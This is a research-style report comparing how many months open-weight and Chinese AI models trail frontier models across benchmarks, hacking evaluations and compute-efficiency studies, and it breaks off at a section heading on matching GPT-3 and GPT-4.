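| October 2025 | Open-weight models since 2023 | Epoch AI, average on the ECI | 3 months (7 points) |
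| Data to December 2025 | Chinese models since 2023 | Epoch AI, average on the ECI | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, item response theory, five subject areas | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Open-weight models since January 2026 | Epoch AI, daily average on the ECI | 4 months (8 points) |
| Mid-2026 | Open-weight models | Time taken to pass the same scores on 17 benchmarks | 8 to 10 months on private tests, 4 to 6 on public ones |
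| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | UK AISI / CAISI, hacking tasks | Well behind, no figure in months |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | scaling01, neighbouring models on the ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Barry, Cyber ECI | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Raschka, composite index | 93 days |

Epoch AI used a generous rule to get its four-month figure for May. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the frontier model was not significantly better. The open-weight model counted as matching the frontier model if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resampled fits. If the rule had required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag would be six months.

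Open-weight models and Chinese models also aren't the same group, although Chinese developers now make most of the best open-weight models. Until 2024, Meta's Llama was among the leading open-weight models, and Chinese models were further behind. This helps explain why Epoch AI found an average lag of three months for open-weight models but seven months for Chinese models over almost the same years.

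Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fits a trend to METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks that models can complete, and finds that open-weight models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months. Closed models' time horizons double every 5.5 months on the same fit, so the leaders can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74 times as long. Mozilla promotes open models, but its estimate of the lag is close to Epoch AI's.

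### Kimi K3: one model, several lags

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. On the company's own list of 35 benchmarks, K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. As scaling01 points out, the list favoured K3. Image and agent tasks made up 24 of the 35 benchmarks, and the list included no tests of hacking, long documents or advanced mathematics.

On the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3 came third behind Fable 5 and Sol. It came out 37 days after Fable 5, which scored higher, and 49 days after Opus 4.8, which scored lower, so its lag was between 1.2 and 1.6 months. Fitted trend lines gave a longer lag of 2.9 months.

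The ECI gave a longer lag. Kimi K3 had no official ECI yet, so scaling01 computed one from the first results published by Epoch AI and Moonshot. The score was 155.5, just above GPT-5.3-Codex (5 February) and below GPT-5.4 Pro (5 March). Counting from those dates gives lags of 5.3 and 4.4 months, while trend lines gave 6.1 months.

The estimate's 90% range was 153.9 to 158.2. On Epoch AI's May scores, the bottom of that range is about the level of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and the top is the level of GPT-5.5, from April 2026. Uncertainty in the score alone therefore means the lag could be anywhere from about three to seven months.

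The two indices differ mainly because they weight abilities differently. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the weight in the Artificial Analysis index, and Kimi K3 did well on both. The ECI also covers FrontierMath, where Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

scaling01 worked out how much this mattered. Across earlier models, a given Artificial Analysis score usually goes with a particular ECI. On that relationship, Kimi K3 should have had an ECI of 158.3, which is GPT-5.5's level and a lag of under three months. Its actual score was almost three points lower, so Kimi K3 was better at what Artificial Analysis emphasizes than at the ECI's wider range of tests.

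The forward-looking lag is even longer. Anthropic had launched Claude Mythos Preview for selected partners on 7 April 2026. scaling01 estimated its ECI at about 161 by converting from Anthropic's own version of the index. Moonshot's models were still 5.5 points short of that score and had been gaining 13.8 points a year, so they would need nearly five more months to reach it.

| Trend | Date it reaches 161 | Months after Mythos Preview | 90% range |
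|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 23 December 2026 | 8.6 | 7.1 to 10.6 |
| Z.AI | 31 December 2026 | 8.8 | 6.6 to 12.5 |
| Best Chinese models | 7 March 2027 | 11.0 | 8.7 to 14.4 |

The forward-looking lag is longer because the leader had sped up. With Mythos Preview included, Anthropic was gaining 25 points a year, nearly twice Moonshot's pace. The long-run forecasts differ even more. On the Artificial Analysis index, the Chinese trend line passes the American one in late 2027, but on the ECI it never does.

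### Public and private tests

Developers can train towards a public benchmark, either deliberately or by collecting web pages that contain its questions. This is harder to do with a private benchmark because the testers don't publish its questions.

The comparison in the first table separates eight private benchmarks from nine public ones. It divides each benchmark into score thresholds, mostly 5 percentage points apart, and measures the lag between the first closed model to pass a threshold and the first open-weight model to do so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 passed them 4.3 months later. Across about 110 such measurements, the recent lag was 8 to 10 months on the private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months on the public ones.

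Followers may trail further on private tests than on public ones because they train more heavily towards the public ones. The way private tests are run may also add to the difference. Testers often run Chinese models through independent hosting companies to keep private questions from leaking, and a badly configured host can lower a model's scores. Some private tests may also favour the leaders, since OpenAI has had access to many of the FrontierMath problems.

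Poor hosting can't fully explain the lag. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud GPUs with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the company's GPQA score, but still found the model far behind on private tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also reports that in September 2026, open-weight models were about seven months behind at reasoning about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture, a subject few developers would think to train for.

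It is less clear whether the gap is growing or shrinking. yaroslavvb found that the gap on the Artificial Analysis index fell from 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months in 2026. The threshold method shows almost the opposite trend, with the gap smallest around January 2025 and growing since, on both private and public tests.

Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, shows that the trend in the lag depends on how it is measured. If the Artificial Analysis trend continued, he calculated, the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026. But when he repeated the calculation for 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag had stayed almost flat, at just under five months. Much of the headline improvement came from coding.

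Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that using one set of benchmarks for all periods is a mistake, because each benchmark belongs to a particular era. This problem affects yaroslavvb's data. The current index uses tests hard enough for 2026, so 2023 models all score near the bottom and their order is partly noise.

### The dispute over CAISI's eight months

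DeepSeek's technical report on V4 Pro implied that the model was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were roughly two months old. CAISI rated it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old.

CAISI also uses item response theory, but it works with individual tasks instead of whole benchmarks and gives every task the same slope. It expresses capability in points, where a 200-point lead means about three times the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The benchmarks behind those totals show where the models differed:

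| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language, private) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, semi-private) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
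| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

DeepSeek's claim that its model roughly equals Opus 4.6 looks fair on the first three tests. The long lag comes mostly from the last three, so the dispute is about how much those tests should count.

CAISI's evaluation is open to reasonable objections. It weights its five subject areas equally, so hacking counts for a fifth of the total, although many buyers have no use for it. The hacking score comes from one benchmark, and CAISI estimated V4 Pro's result from only some of the tasks. Outsiders can't check PortBench, which CAISI built and has not published. CAISI used basic agent software with a fixed token budget, and a developer could probably get better results with software suited to its own model. CAISI is also part of the US government, which is competing with China.

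In its defence, CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw any results, so it didn't pick them based on how badly DeepSeek scored. It also controlled the agent software and token budgets across models. It reported findings in DeepSeek's favour, including that V4 Pro was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American model in ability and price, on five of seven benchmarks.

CAISI's figure is the better guide to how a model will do on unfamiliar work, and the private benchmarks in the 17-test comparison suggest a similar lag. DeepSeek's figure fairly describes V4 Pro in well-tested areas such as mathematics. The pattern predates V4 Pro. In November 2025, CAISI (2025) found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking beat GPT-5 on one mathematics test, 93.1 to 91.8, but trailed it 50.5 to 65.6 on CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting software flaws.

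### Hacking ability

Governments watch the hacking ability of AI models closely because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The lag between the leading models and open-weight ones is roughly the time defenders have to prepare.

AISI tested models on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks that they had to break into step by step. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one from five months earlier. On a 32-step attack on an imaginary company, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI had found lags of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed.

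AISI warned this might not last, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had just made some of the largest jumps it had recorded. The joint test of Kimi K3, also in July, suggests followers had not yet made similar jumps. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%, but it never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The strongest models achieved this on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

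UK AISI / CAISI found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average on the company network, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. But it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, a result only four public closed models had achieved before. CAISI had judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released, but well below the strongest American models. Barry's estimate of a 6 to 7 month lag for GLM-5.3 in October is at the long end of AISI's July range.

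### Errors in both directions

Training towards public benchmarks and the leaders' habit of holding back their best models both make measured lags too short. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch, so a lag counted from February would be 1.4 months longer. Epoch AI gives both as reasons why its four-month estimate may be too low.

Scores also don't account for the number of reasoning tokens used to achieve them, and scaling01 notes that Kimi K3 needs more than American models for a given result. scaling01 also estimates that more thorough safety testing could delay American releases by another month. If so, the gap between when the two sides finish comparable models is longer than the gap between their release dates.

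Weak test setups make measured lags too long. AISI used independent hosts and did not tune its software to each open-weight model, and it acknowledges that it probably underestimated these models slightly. Evaluators also tend to test more closed models than open ones, which lengthens the measured lag further. The first closed model to pass a threshold often does so by luck, and testing more models gives more chances for an early lucky result.

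The errors that make the lag seem too short look larger than those that make it seem too long. AISI calls its own underestimate slight, while the lags measured on public and private tests differ by around four months.

### After GPT-6 Astra

According to Mozilla, the best open-weight model was five ECI points behind the leader on 1 September 2026. GPT-6 Astra came out two days later, and Epoch AI initially scored it two points above Claude Fable 5.1 and four above GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap therefore probably grew to between seven and nine points.

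Yet in October, newspapers reported a record-low gap between the best Chinese and American models. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) cites a figure of about 3% from Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research firm, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. The firm's figure was 9% in May and 6% in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026).

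A percentage gap in scores doesn't measure how far a follower trails in time. Kimi K3 scored 2.8% below Fable 5 on the ECI in July but was about five months behind the frontier. The percentage also depends on the tests used. Stanford's AI Index, as quoted by China Daily, reported a gap of 2.7% in March, when Bloomberg Intelligence's figure was far higher.

Results on the Artificial Analysis index were very different in the same month. 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, describes the late summer as a gloomy period for Chinese developers, who had released fast, cheap models but no flagship since Kimi K3. The best open-weight model was 12 points behind the best closed one on the index, about a fifth of the leader's score.

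On 23 October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on that index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 on 58 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, all on 53 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). By this measure, a follower had matched GPT-6 Astra in 50 days. But the same index had put Kimi K3 months closer to the frontier than the ECI did, so this is weak evidence of a match in general ability. On the ECI, Astra and Opus 5.5 shared first place that week, ahead of Gemini 4 Argon and Fable 5.1 on 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Fable 5.1 had risen from 164, probably because Epoch AI recalculates the index as new results come in.

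Raschka gives Kimi K3.1 Pro a lag of 93 days and Amazon's open-weight Ergo a lag of 177 days. Dborin's trend line had predicted a lag of zero for 3 December, the day Raschka's post came out. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that the lags were measured on the Progress Index, which launched in late October, and that the model Ergo matched was Fable 5.

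This gives a rough check on scaling01's forecast. The date 93 days before Kimi K3.1 Pro's release falls in late July, after Fable 5 came out, so Kimi K3.1 Pro must be above Fable 5 on this index. Fable 5's ECI is within about a point of Mythos Preview's. If the ECI agrees with the Progress Index, Moonshot came close to Mythos Preview's level after about six and a half months, two months earlier than the central forecast.

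EconoTimes also reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 to 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, 11 to 12 points behind the leaders. That conflicts with its October score of 55. The lower score and wider gap are close to those of the previous best open-weight model, so they may be out of date. They may also come from a revised index or a lower reasoning setting. Either way, the three-point gap from October is no longer current, because Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

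The November reports are forecasts. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says the gap could be up to nine months, and blames export controls, China's still-maturing chip technology and the crackdown on distillation. A forecast of this kind doesn't contradict a lag of about three months for a model released in October.

Slower releases alone could produce an average lag of nine months. Suppose a company is three months behind on each release day. If it releases a major model every six months, its lag grows from three months to nine before the next release and averages six. If the next model takes a year, as Moonshot expects if it loses all access to overseas computing, the lag grows to fifteen months and averages nine. Other Chinese developers would release models during some of that wait, but Z.AI, the most obvious candidate to do so, also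 faces delays.

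## Statistical studies of what separates leaders from followers

Followers might trail because they have too little compute, worse methods and data, or both, and the measured lags don't show which. Controlled experiments could separate these causes, but no company publishes such experiments on its best models. Researchers instead collect data on existing models and estimate how much of the difference in scores is associated with compute, release date and developer.

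### Compute and "secret sauce"

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, did this for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They measured ability with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the academic exam MMLU, and adjusted the scores so that guessing earns nothing. Their regression, a formula fitted to all the models at once, is

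ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

Here y is a model's score, c is its training compute and β₀ is a constant. The term δ is the same for all models from one period, so it captures progress that every developer shares. The term ν is the same for all models from one developer and captures the company's "secret sauce", which includes private methods, good data and any stronger models it learned from. The remainder, ε, is specific to the individual model.

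The left-hand side is the log-odds of a correct answer. A score of 50% means odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. The best-fit β is 0.79, so ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by e^0.79 = 2.2. A model that scored 50% would then score 2.2/3.2 = 69%, and another tenfold increase would take it to 83%. If a leader scores 80%, a follower with equally good methods and a tenth of the compute would score about 64%.

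The same β converts the other terms into compute. A gain of δ in log-odds is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(δ/β). Shared progress added 0.69 to the log-odds between the first period (October 2022 to September 2023) and the last (July 2024 to March 2025), equivalent to multiplying compute by 7.5. The midpoints of those periods are about 19 months apart, so the average rate is a factor of roughly 3.5 per year. Progress wasn't steady, since the whole gain had appeared by the middle period (October 2023 to June 2024).

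Compute efficiency varied more between developers than between periods. Compared with a group of small developers, DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently, and Microsoft and Nvidia about 60 times as efficiently, with a maximum of 61. Efficiency also varied widely among models from the same company. After allowing for compute and release date, the model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as the one at the 10th.

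Across all 809 models, compute explains only 32% of the variation in scores, and nearly half is specific to the individual model. Compute explains more at the frontier, because the best models differ so much in compute. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of the best early model's performance to compute, and 88% of the best late model's. The table shows how they account for the change in log-odds between those two models, and between the smallest models from major developers that scored at least 15%.

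| Source of the change | Best models: Llama 2 70B (30.2%) to GPT-4.5 (84.6%) | Smallest models above 15%: Flan-UL2 (16.6%) to Minitron 4B (18.0%) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

The compute used for the best model rose about 5,000-fold, enough by itself to explain the whole improvement. Meanwhile, the compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold, or almost 8,000-fold if small developers are included. On this evidence, a follower with little compute can reach a modest fixed level with better methods, but will fall behind at the frontier.

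### Problems with the compute figures

The frontier result depends heavily on estimates of how much compute the top models used. For large closed models, Mertens and colleagues took these estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai and acknowledge that they are very uncertain. Their data lists GPT-4.5 at 10^27.6 FLOP (about 4e27), which is 8 to 40 times Epoch AI's hardware-based estimate of 1e26 to 5e26. If β stays the same, using Epoch AI's range reduces compute's contribution from 2.9 to between 1.7 and 2.2. Compute would then explain 65% to 87% of the improvement instead of more than 100%.

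The −1.3 in the table may also partly reflect an overestimate of GPT-4.5's compute. It compares Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, each measured against its own company's usual efficiency. According to the regression's coefficients, Llama 2 70B was about 12 times as efficient as Meta's models usually were, and GPT-4.5 was about a quarter as efficient as OpenAI's. GPT-4.5 did disappoint people, but a compute estimate that was far too high would also make it look inefficient.

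To check their findings, the team repeated the analysis without the website's estimates. The best late model was then DeepSeek V3, and compute still looked like the main cause of progress. But the regression used a training compute of about 6e25 FLOP for DeepSeek V3, which matches a calculation using all 671 billion of its parameters. DeepSeek V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides its parameters into groups called experts and uses only a few of them for each token, and only the parameters in use should count towards training compute. It uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.3e24 FLOP.

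With the lower figure and the same β, compute accounts for 0.5 of the 1.8 rise from Llama 2 70B to DeepSeek V3, rather than 1.5. DeepSeek's estimated efficiency would also be far more than 2.3 times that of the small developers. Correcting every such model would change β as well, so a reliable answer requires rerunning the regression. Until then, the team's 80% to 90% for the frontier is better read as "a large share".

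### What the secret sauce includes

The 61-fold difference between developers compares the most efficient company with a group of small developers, so it doesn't mean that the leaders' methods are 61 times better than their closest rivals'. The two most efficient companies, Nvidia and Microsoft, also weren't at the frontier. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a larger model and then distilling the larger model into it. Microsoft trained its small Phi models largely on synthetic text. The regression counts only the small model's compute, so part of the apparent efficiency comes from larger models. Followers can use these techniques too.

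The sample contains too few models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to say much about them. OpenAI's estimated efficiency is about 10 times that of the small developers, but the standard error gives a 95% range of roughly 0.2 to 550 times. The study therefore can't show whether OpenAI had better methods than DeepSeek in early 2025.

The number of independent observations is also smaller than 809. In the leaderboard that supplied most of the data, 770 entries were versions of 211 base models, many of them modified by other people. MMLU-Pro is a single exam, but the team got similar results with hard competition mathematics, where shared progress was equivalent to using 11 times the compute and the gap between efficient and inefficient models grew to 186 times.

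A tenfold difference in compute may also matter less among the strongest models. When Mertens and colleagues looked only at major developers' larger models, β fell to 0.47, which means that ten times more compute would raise a score of 50% to only 61%. This could be due to diminishing returns or to random errors in the compute estimates, which make the fitted slope flatter than the true one.

The study left out ten reasoning models because it had no data on the compute they use while answering. Including them made frontier progress look less dependent on compute, though compute remained the largest factor. GPT-5 also suggests a smaller role for compute, since it outperformed GPT-4.5, the best model in the sample, very likely with less training compute.

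### How quickly the same level gets cheaper

A follower also needs to know how fast the compute required for a fixed level of performance falls. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate. It collects results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard tests of text prediction, and modifies Hoffmann's loss formula so that each parameter and training token counts for more every year.

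Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. This 2.8-fold annual reduction implies an efficiency gain of around 22,000 times from 2014 to 2023, though they never observed a gain that large in their data. They still attributed 60% to 95% of the improvement in performance to larger models and datasets, because compute had grown about a millionfold.

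Their formula assumes that everyone has equally good methods in any given year. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows how this assumption can distort the estimated rate of progress. Companies choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work. If those with better methods also use more data, the formula attributes some of the methods' effect to data, and the estimate is too low. If better methods let a company use less data, the estimate is too high. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year was estimated at 16.5% in the first case and 93% in the second.

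Whitfill also compared estimates of the exponent for data, which is about 0.37 in controlled experiments and about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' study. If selection caused the whole difference, Ho and colleagues would have overstated progress about ninefold, and the required compute would halve roughly every six years instead of every eight months. He calls this a first pass, since the studies differ in many other ways. The selection problem also applies to Mertens and colleagues' study. Their developer term allows for lasting differences between companies, but not for a company that decides on a huge run because its latest method did well in small tests.

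A newer estimate uses the ECI. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, assume that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

C = k ln(F) + b

C is capability, F is training compute and b reflects the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of k uses three families of Llama models, because Meta had trained several sizes in each family with the same recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. Among the models with the highest b at each date, which represent the best methods available, it fell by a factor of about 9 each year, with a range of 3 to 40.

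The range for the most capable models is even wider, from 1 to 50 times a year, mainly because the Llama families give different estimates. The first two give 4 to 5 times a year, while Llama 3.1 gives 20. Added compute improved Llama 3.1 less, so the formula attributes more of the whole industry's progress to methods. It is a concern that an industry-wide estimate depends so much on one company's models.

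The central estimate is that better methods and data accounted for a little over half of the frontier's yearly gain. This conflicts with the regression in which compute accounted for all of it. The ECI data includes reasoning models up to GPT-5, which probably explains much of the difference.

### Catching up versus moving the frontier

Matching an existing model is easier than being the first to reach its level, because the follower knows that the level is possible and can learn from the stronger model's outputs, which is called distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that distillation doesn't help the next training run at the leader's own scale surpass the leader's model. So even if followers catch up quickly, that doesn't imply that a leader with constant compute would improve equally fast.

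Aaron Scher, whose 2025 estimate Epoch AI includes in its review, measured catch-up directly. He divided the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index into score thresholds and tracked how the least compute any model had used to reach each one fell between 2023 and 2025. Across the thresholds, the weighted average reduction was nearly 60-fold a year, and the median was 16-fold. After considering other evidence, Scher guessed 20-fold, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

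Two Alibaba models show how the rate can be so high. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training compute, a rate of about 40 times a year. But part of that saving came from using more compute elsewhere. The newer model reasons at length before answering and uses so many more tokens that it can cost more to run. It probably also learned from a larger Qwen model.

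Critics of Scher's method objected that a few unusual models can set the trend. Some thresholds had only two record-setting models, and one produced an estimated improvement of 30,000 times a year. In a more extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with around a fifth of the training compute. Extended over a year, that would be a 240-million-fold improvement, but the figure is so high because Grok 4 used an unusually large amount of compute for its performance.

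The headline figure was fairly robust to one such test. Without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, two models that critics considered inefficient, the average fell from nearly 60 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. Newer models may also be better tuned to the benchmarks, which would exaggerate the trend. The two sides were fairly close by the end of the argument, with Scher forecasting a 20-fold reduction over the following year for one score level and a leading critic forecasting 13-fold.

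| Source | Basis | Yearly reduction in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Text prediction, 2012 to 2023 | 2.8 times | 1.8 to 5.3 |
| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro, shared progress only | about 3.5 times | – |
| Ho and colleagues | ECI, most capable models | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues | ECI, best methods | 9 times | 3 to 40 |
| Scher | Catch-up, 2023 to 2025 | 16 times (median), nearly 60 (average) | 2 to 200 for his overall guess |
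| Epoch AI | Judgement from the published estimates | 10 times | 2 to 50 |

A follower with 5e24 FLOP, a tenth of GPT-5's estimated compute, would have to wait for methods to become ten times more efficient before it could match GPT-5. That would take 25 months from GPT-5's release if efficiency grows by a factor of 3 a year, 12 months if it grows by a factor of 10, and 7 months if it grows by a factor of 60. For catch-up, a factor between 10 and 20 a year looks more plausible than either extreme, since the lowest estimates cover only pre-training and the highest are based on a handful of models.

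### Methods that work better at scale

All these estimates assume that better methods reduce the compute needed by the same factor for large and small developers. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold improvement. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, they argue instead that most of the gain has depended on scale.

The team began with ablation experiments, in which researchers remove or replace one part of a model and measure how much more compute it then needs to reach the same loss. They tested several changes that developers had adopted, including different ways to encode word order, keep the numbers inside a model stable and adjust its parameters. Most of these changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together with the switch to the Transformer, the design behind almost all current language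 models, they reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the individual savings had given a prediction of 21.7, so some of the changes evidently overlapped.

Adding published estimates for better data, mixture-of-experts designs and better tokenization brought the total to about 76-fold, leaving an almost 300-fold gap.

The team then compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. They trained both at many sizes, up to 29 million parameters. As compute C grew, the LSTM's reducible loss fell as C^−0.067 and the Transformer's as C^−0.093. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a weak level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a stronger one. Because the Transformer's loss falls faster, the fitted curves imply that this ratio nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute.

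When the curves were extended to 1.3e22 FLOP, the study's figure for a typical notable model in 2023, the Transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. Switching from Kaplan's rule for dividing compute to Hoffmann's added a factor of 3.7. Smaller improvements brought the total reduction to a factor of 3,360, with the Transformer and the switch to Hoffmann's rule accounting for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. At 1e16 FLOP, the total was only a factor of about 20.

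### What scale-dependence means for a follower

A compute gap puts a follower further behind when the curve is steeper. If both sides use LSTMs, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute has a reducible loss 17% higher than the leader's. If both use Transformers of the kind Gundlach and colleagues tested, it is 24% higher. Switching to Transformers therefore helps both developers but widens the relative gap in loss between them. An improvement that saved everyone the same fraction of compute would leave that gap unchanged.

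Their formula for the change from Kaplan's rule to Hoffmann's shows the same effect at today's scale. For a leader with GPT-6 Astra's estimated 7e26 FLOP, switching to the better rule would be equivalent to multiplying compute by about 320. For a follower with a tenth of that compute, the multiplier would be about 110. These are long extrapolations, and no one still uses Kaplan's rule. But they show that a laboratory with 7e25 FLOP gets most of the benefit of scale, while university groups and hobbyists lose far more of it.

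The danger is greater for a follower whose compute stops growing. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures to compare growing compute with fixed compute. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months with compute growing as it did historically, but would have doubled about every 13 months with compute held at 1e18 FLOP. Nearly all of the gain at fixed compute would have come from the Transformer. A laboratory that can't add compute because of export controls or lack of money therefore can't assume that it will reach the next level of capability through efficiency gains at the industry's usual rate.

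Past rates are also hard to apply to the future, because they depend on the architecture used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts models of growing size. The models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs rises by about 63% a year, but their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at a factor of two. A follower that already uses Transformers gains nothing more from their growing advantage over LSTMs.

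### Was it scale or data?

The largest experiments behind these curves used around 1e18 FLOP or less, so the 2023 result extrapolates about four orders of magnitude beyond them. Over that range, small errors in the exponents become large errors in the estimated gain. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% either way, holding the result at 1e16 FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860 times. They also acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might have scaled better. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats their finding that progress has favoured large scales as conclusive. That seems right for the Transformer within the tested range, but too strong for the size of the effect at frontier levels of compute.

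Some evidence suggests they understated it. They counted mixture-of-experts designs as a constant twofold saving, but Forethought cites one study that found a 7-fold saving at 1e22 FLOP and another that found a 20-fold saving at 1e20 FLOP. In both studies, the saving grew with compute.

A more serious gap is that the team didn't test the effect of data. All its models learned from the same collection of web text, so the experiments couldn't detect gains from choosing better text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined model designs from GPT-2 to OLMo 2 with datasets from 2019 to 2025 and found that most of the improvement came from the datasets. They warn that it would be naive to conclude that the work on models mattered much less.

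Millidge had reached a similar view in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), though he saw signs that new designs and training methods were starting to contribute more. Epoch AI thinks data and scale were both important. It notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by methods that need scale.

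Followers are better off if the data explanation is mostly right, because a small laboratory can filter and rewrite text about as well as a large one, and the filtering experiments suggest that the small laboratory gains more from it. If past progress came mainly from methods that help mostly at large scale, followers would gain less by copying the leader's methods without its compute.

### The compute needed to invent something

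A follower that can't copy a method may have to find its own. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much compute that takes. He listed 36 pre-training innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3, and added up the compute for the experiments in each original paper.

Many of the 36 innovations took little compute to develop. The experiments that introduced the Transformer used about 4e19 FLOP, less than a millionth of GPT-5's estimated training compute, on one machine with eight GPUs. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no training because they did the same calculation faster. Developers could have found about half of the 36 with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or with only eight H100s. DeepSeek developed 5 of the 17 innovations that Barnett counted for V3, and other organizations, including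 academic groups, developed the rest.

Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the amount required grew about 2.5-fold a year, and Barnett projects that a typical one will need 1e24 FLOP by 2028. Frontier training compute grew faster, at about fivefold a year. If a laboratory keeps a constant fraction of the leader's compute, published kinds of research should therefore take a smaller share of that compute over time.

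His totals leave out failed experiments, the earlier research each paper built on, and everything OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have kept secret. They also miss much of the cost of checking whether an idea still works in a large model. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale and then fail at large scale. An idea can also look unimpressive at small scale and do well at large scale. At 1e16 FLOP the Transformer's lead over the LSTM was modest, so a laboratory that can afford only small tests could pass over the next invention like it.

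## Case histories of followers, with and without large compute

Companies that started behind the leaders had very different budgets, and only some caught up. Comparing them is a natural experiment, but a rough one, because the companies also differed in staff, data and luck.

### Matching GPT-3 and GPT-4

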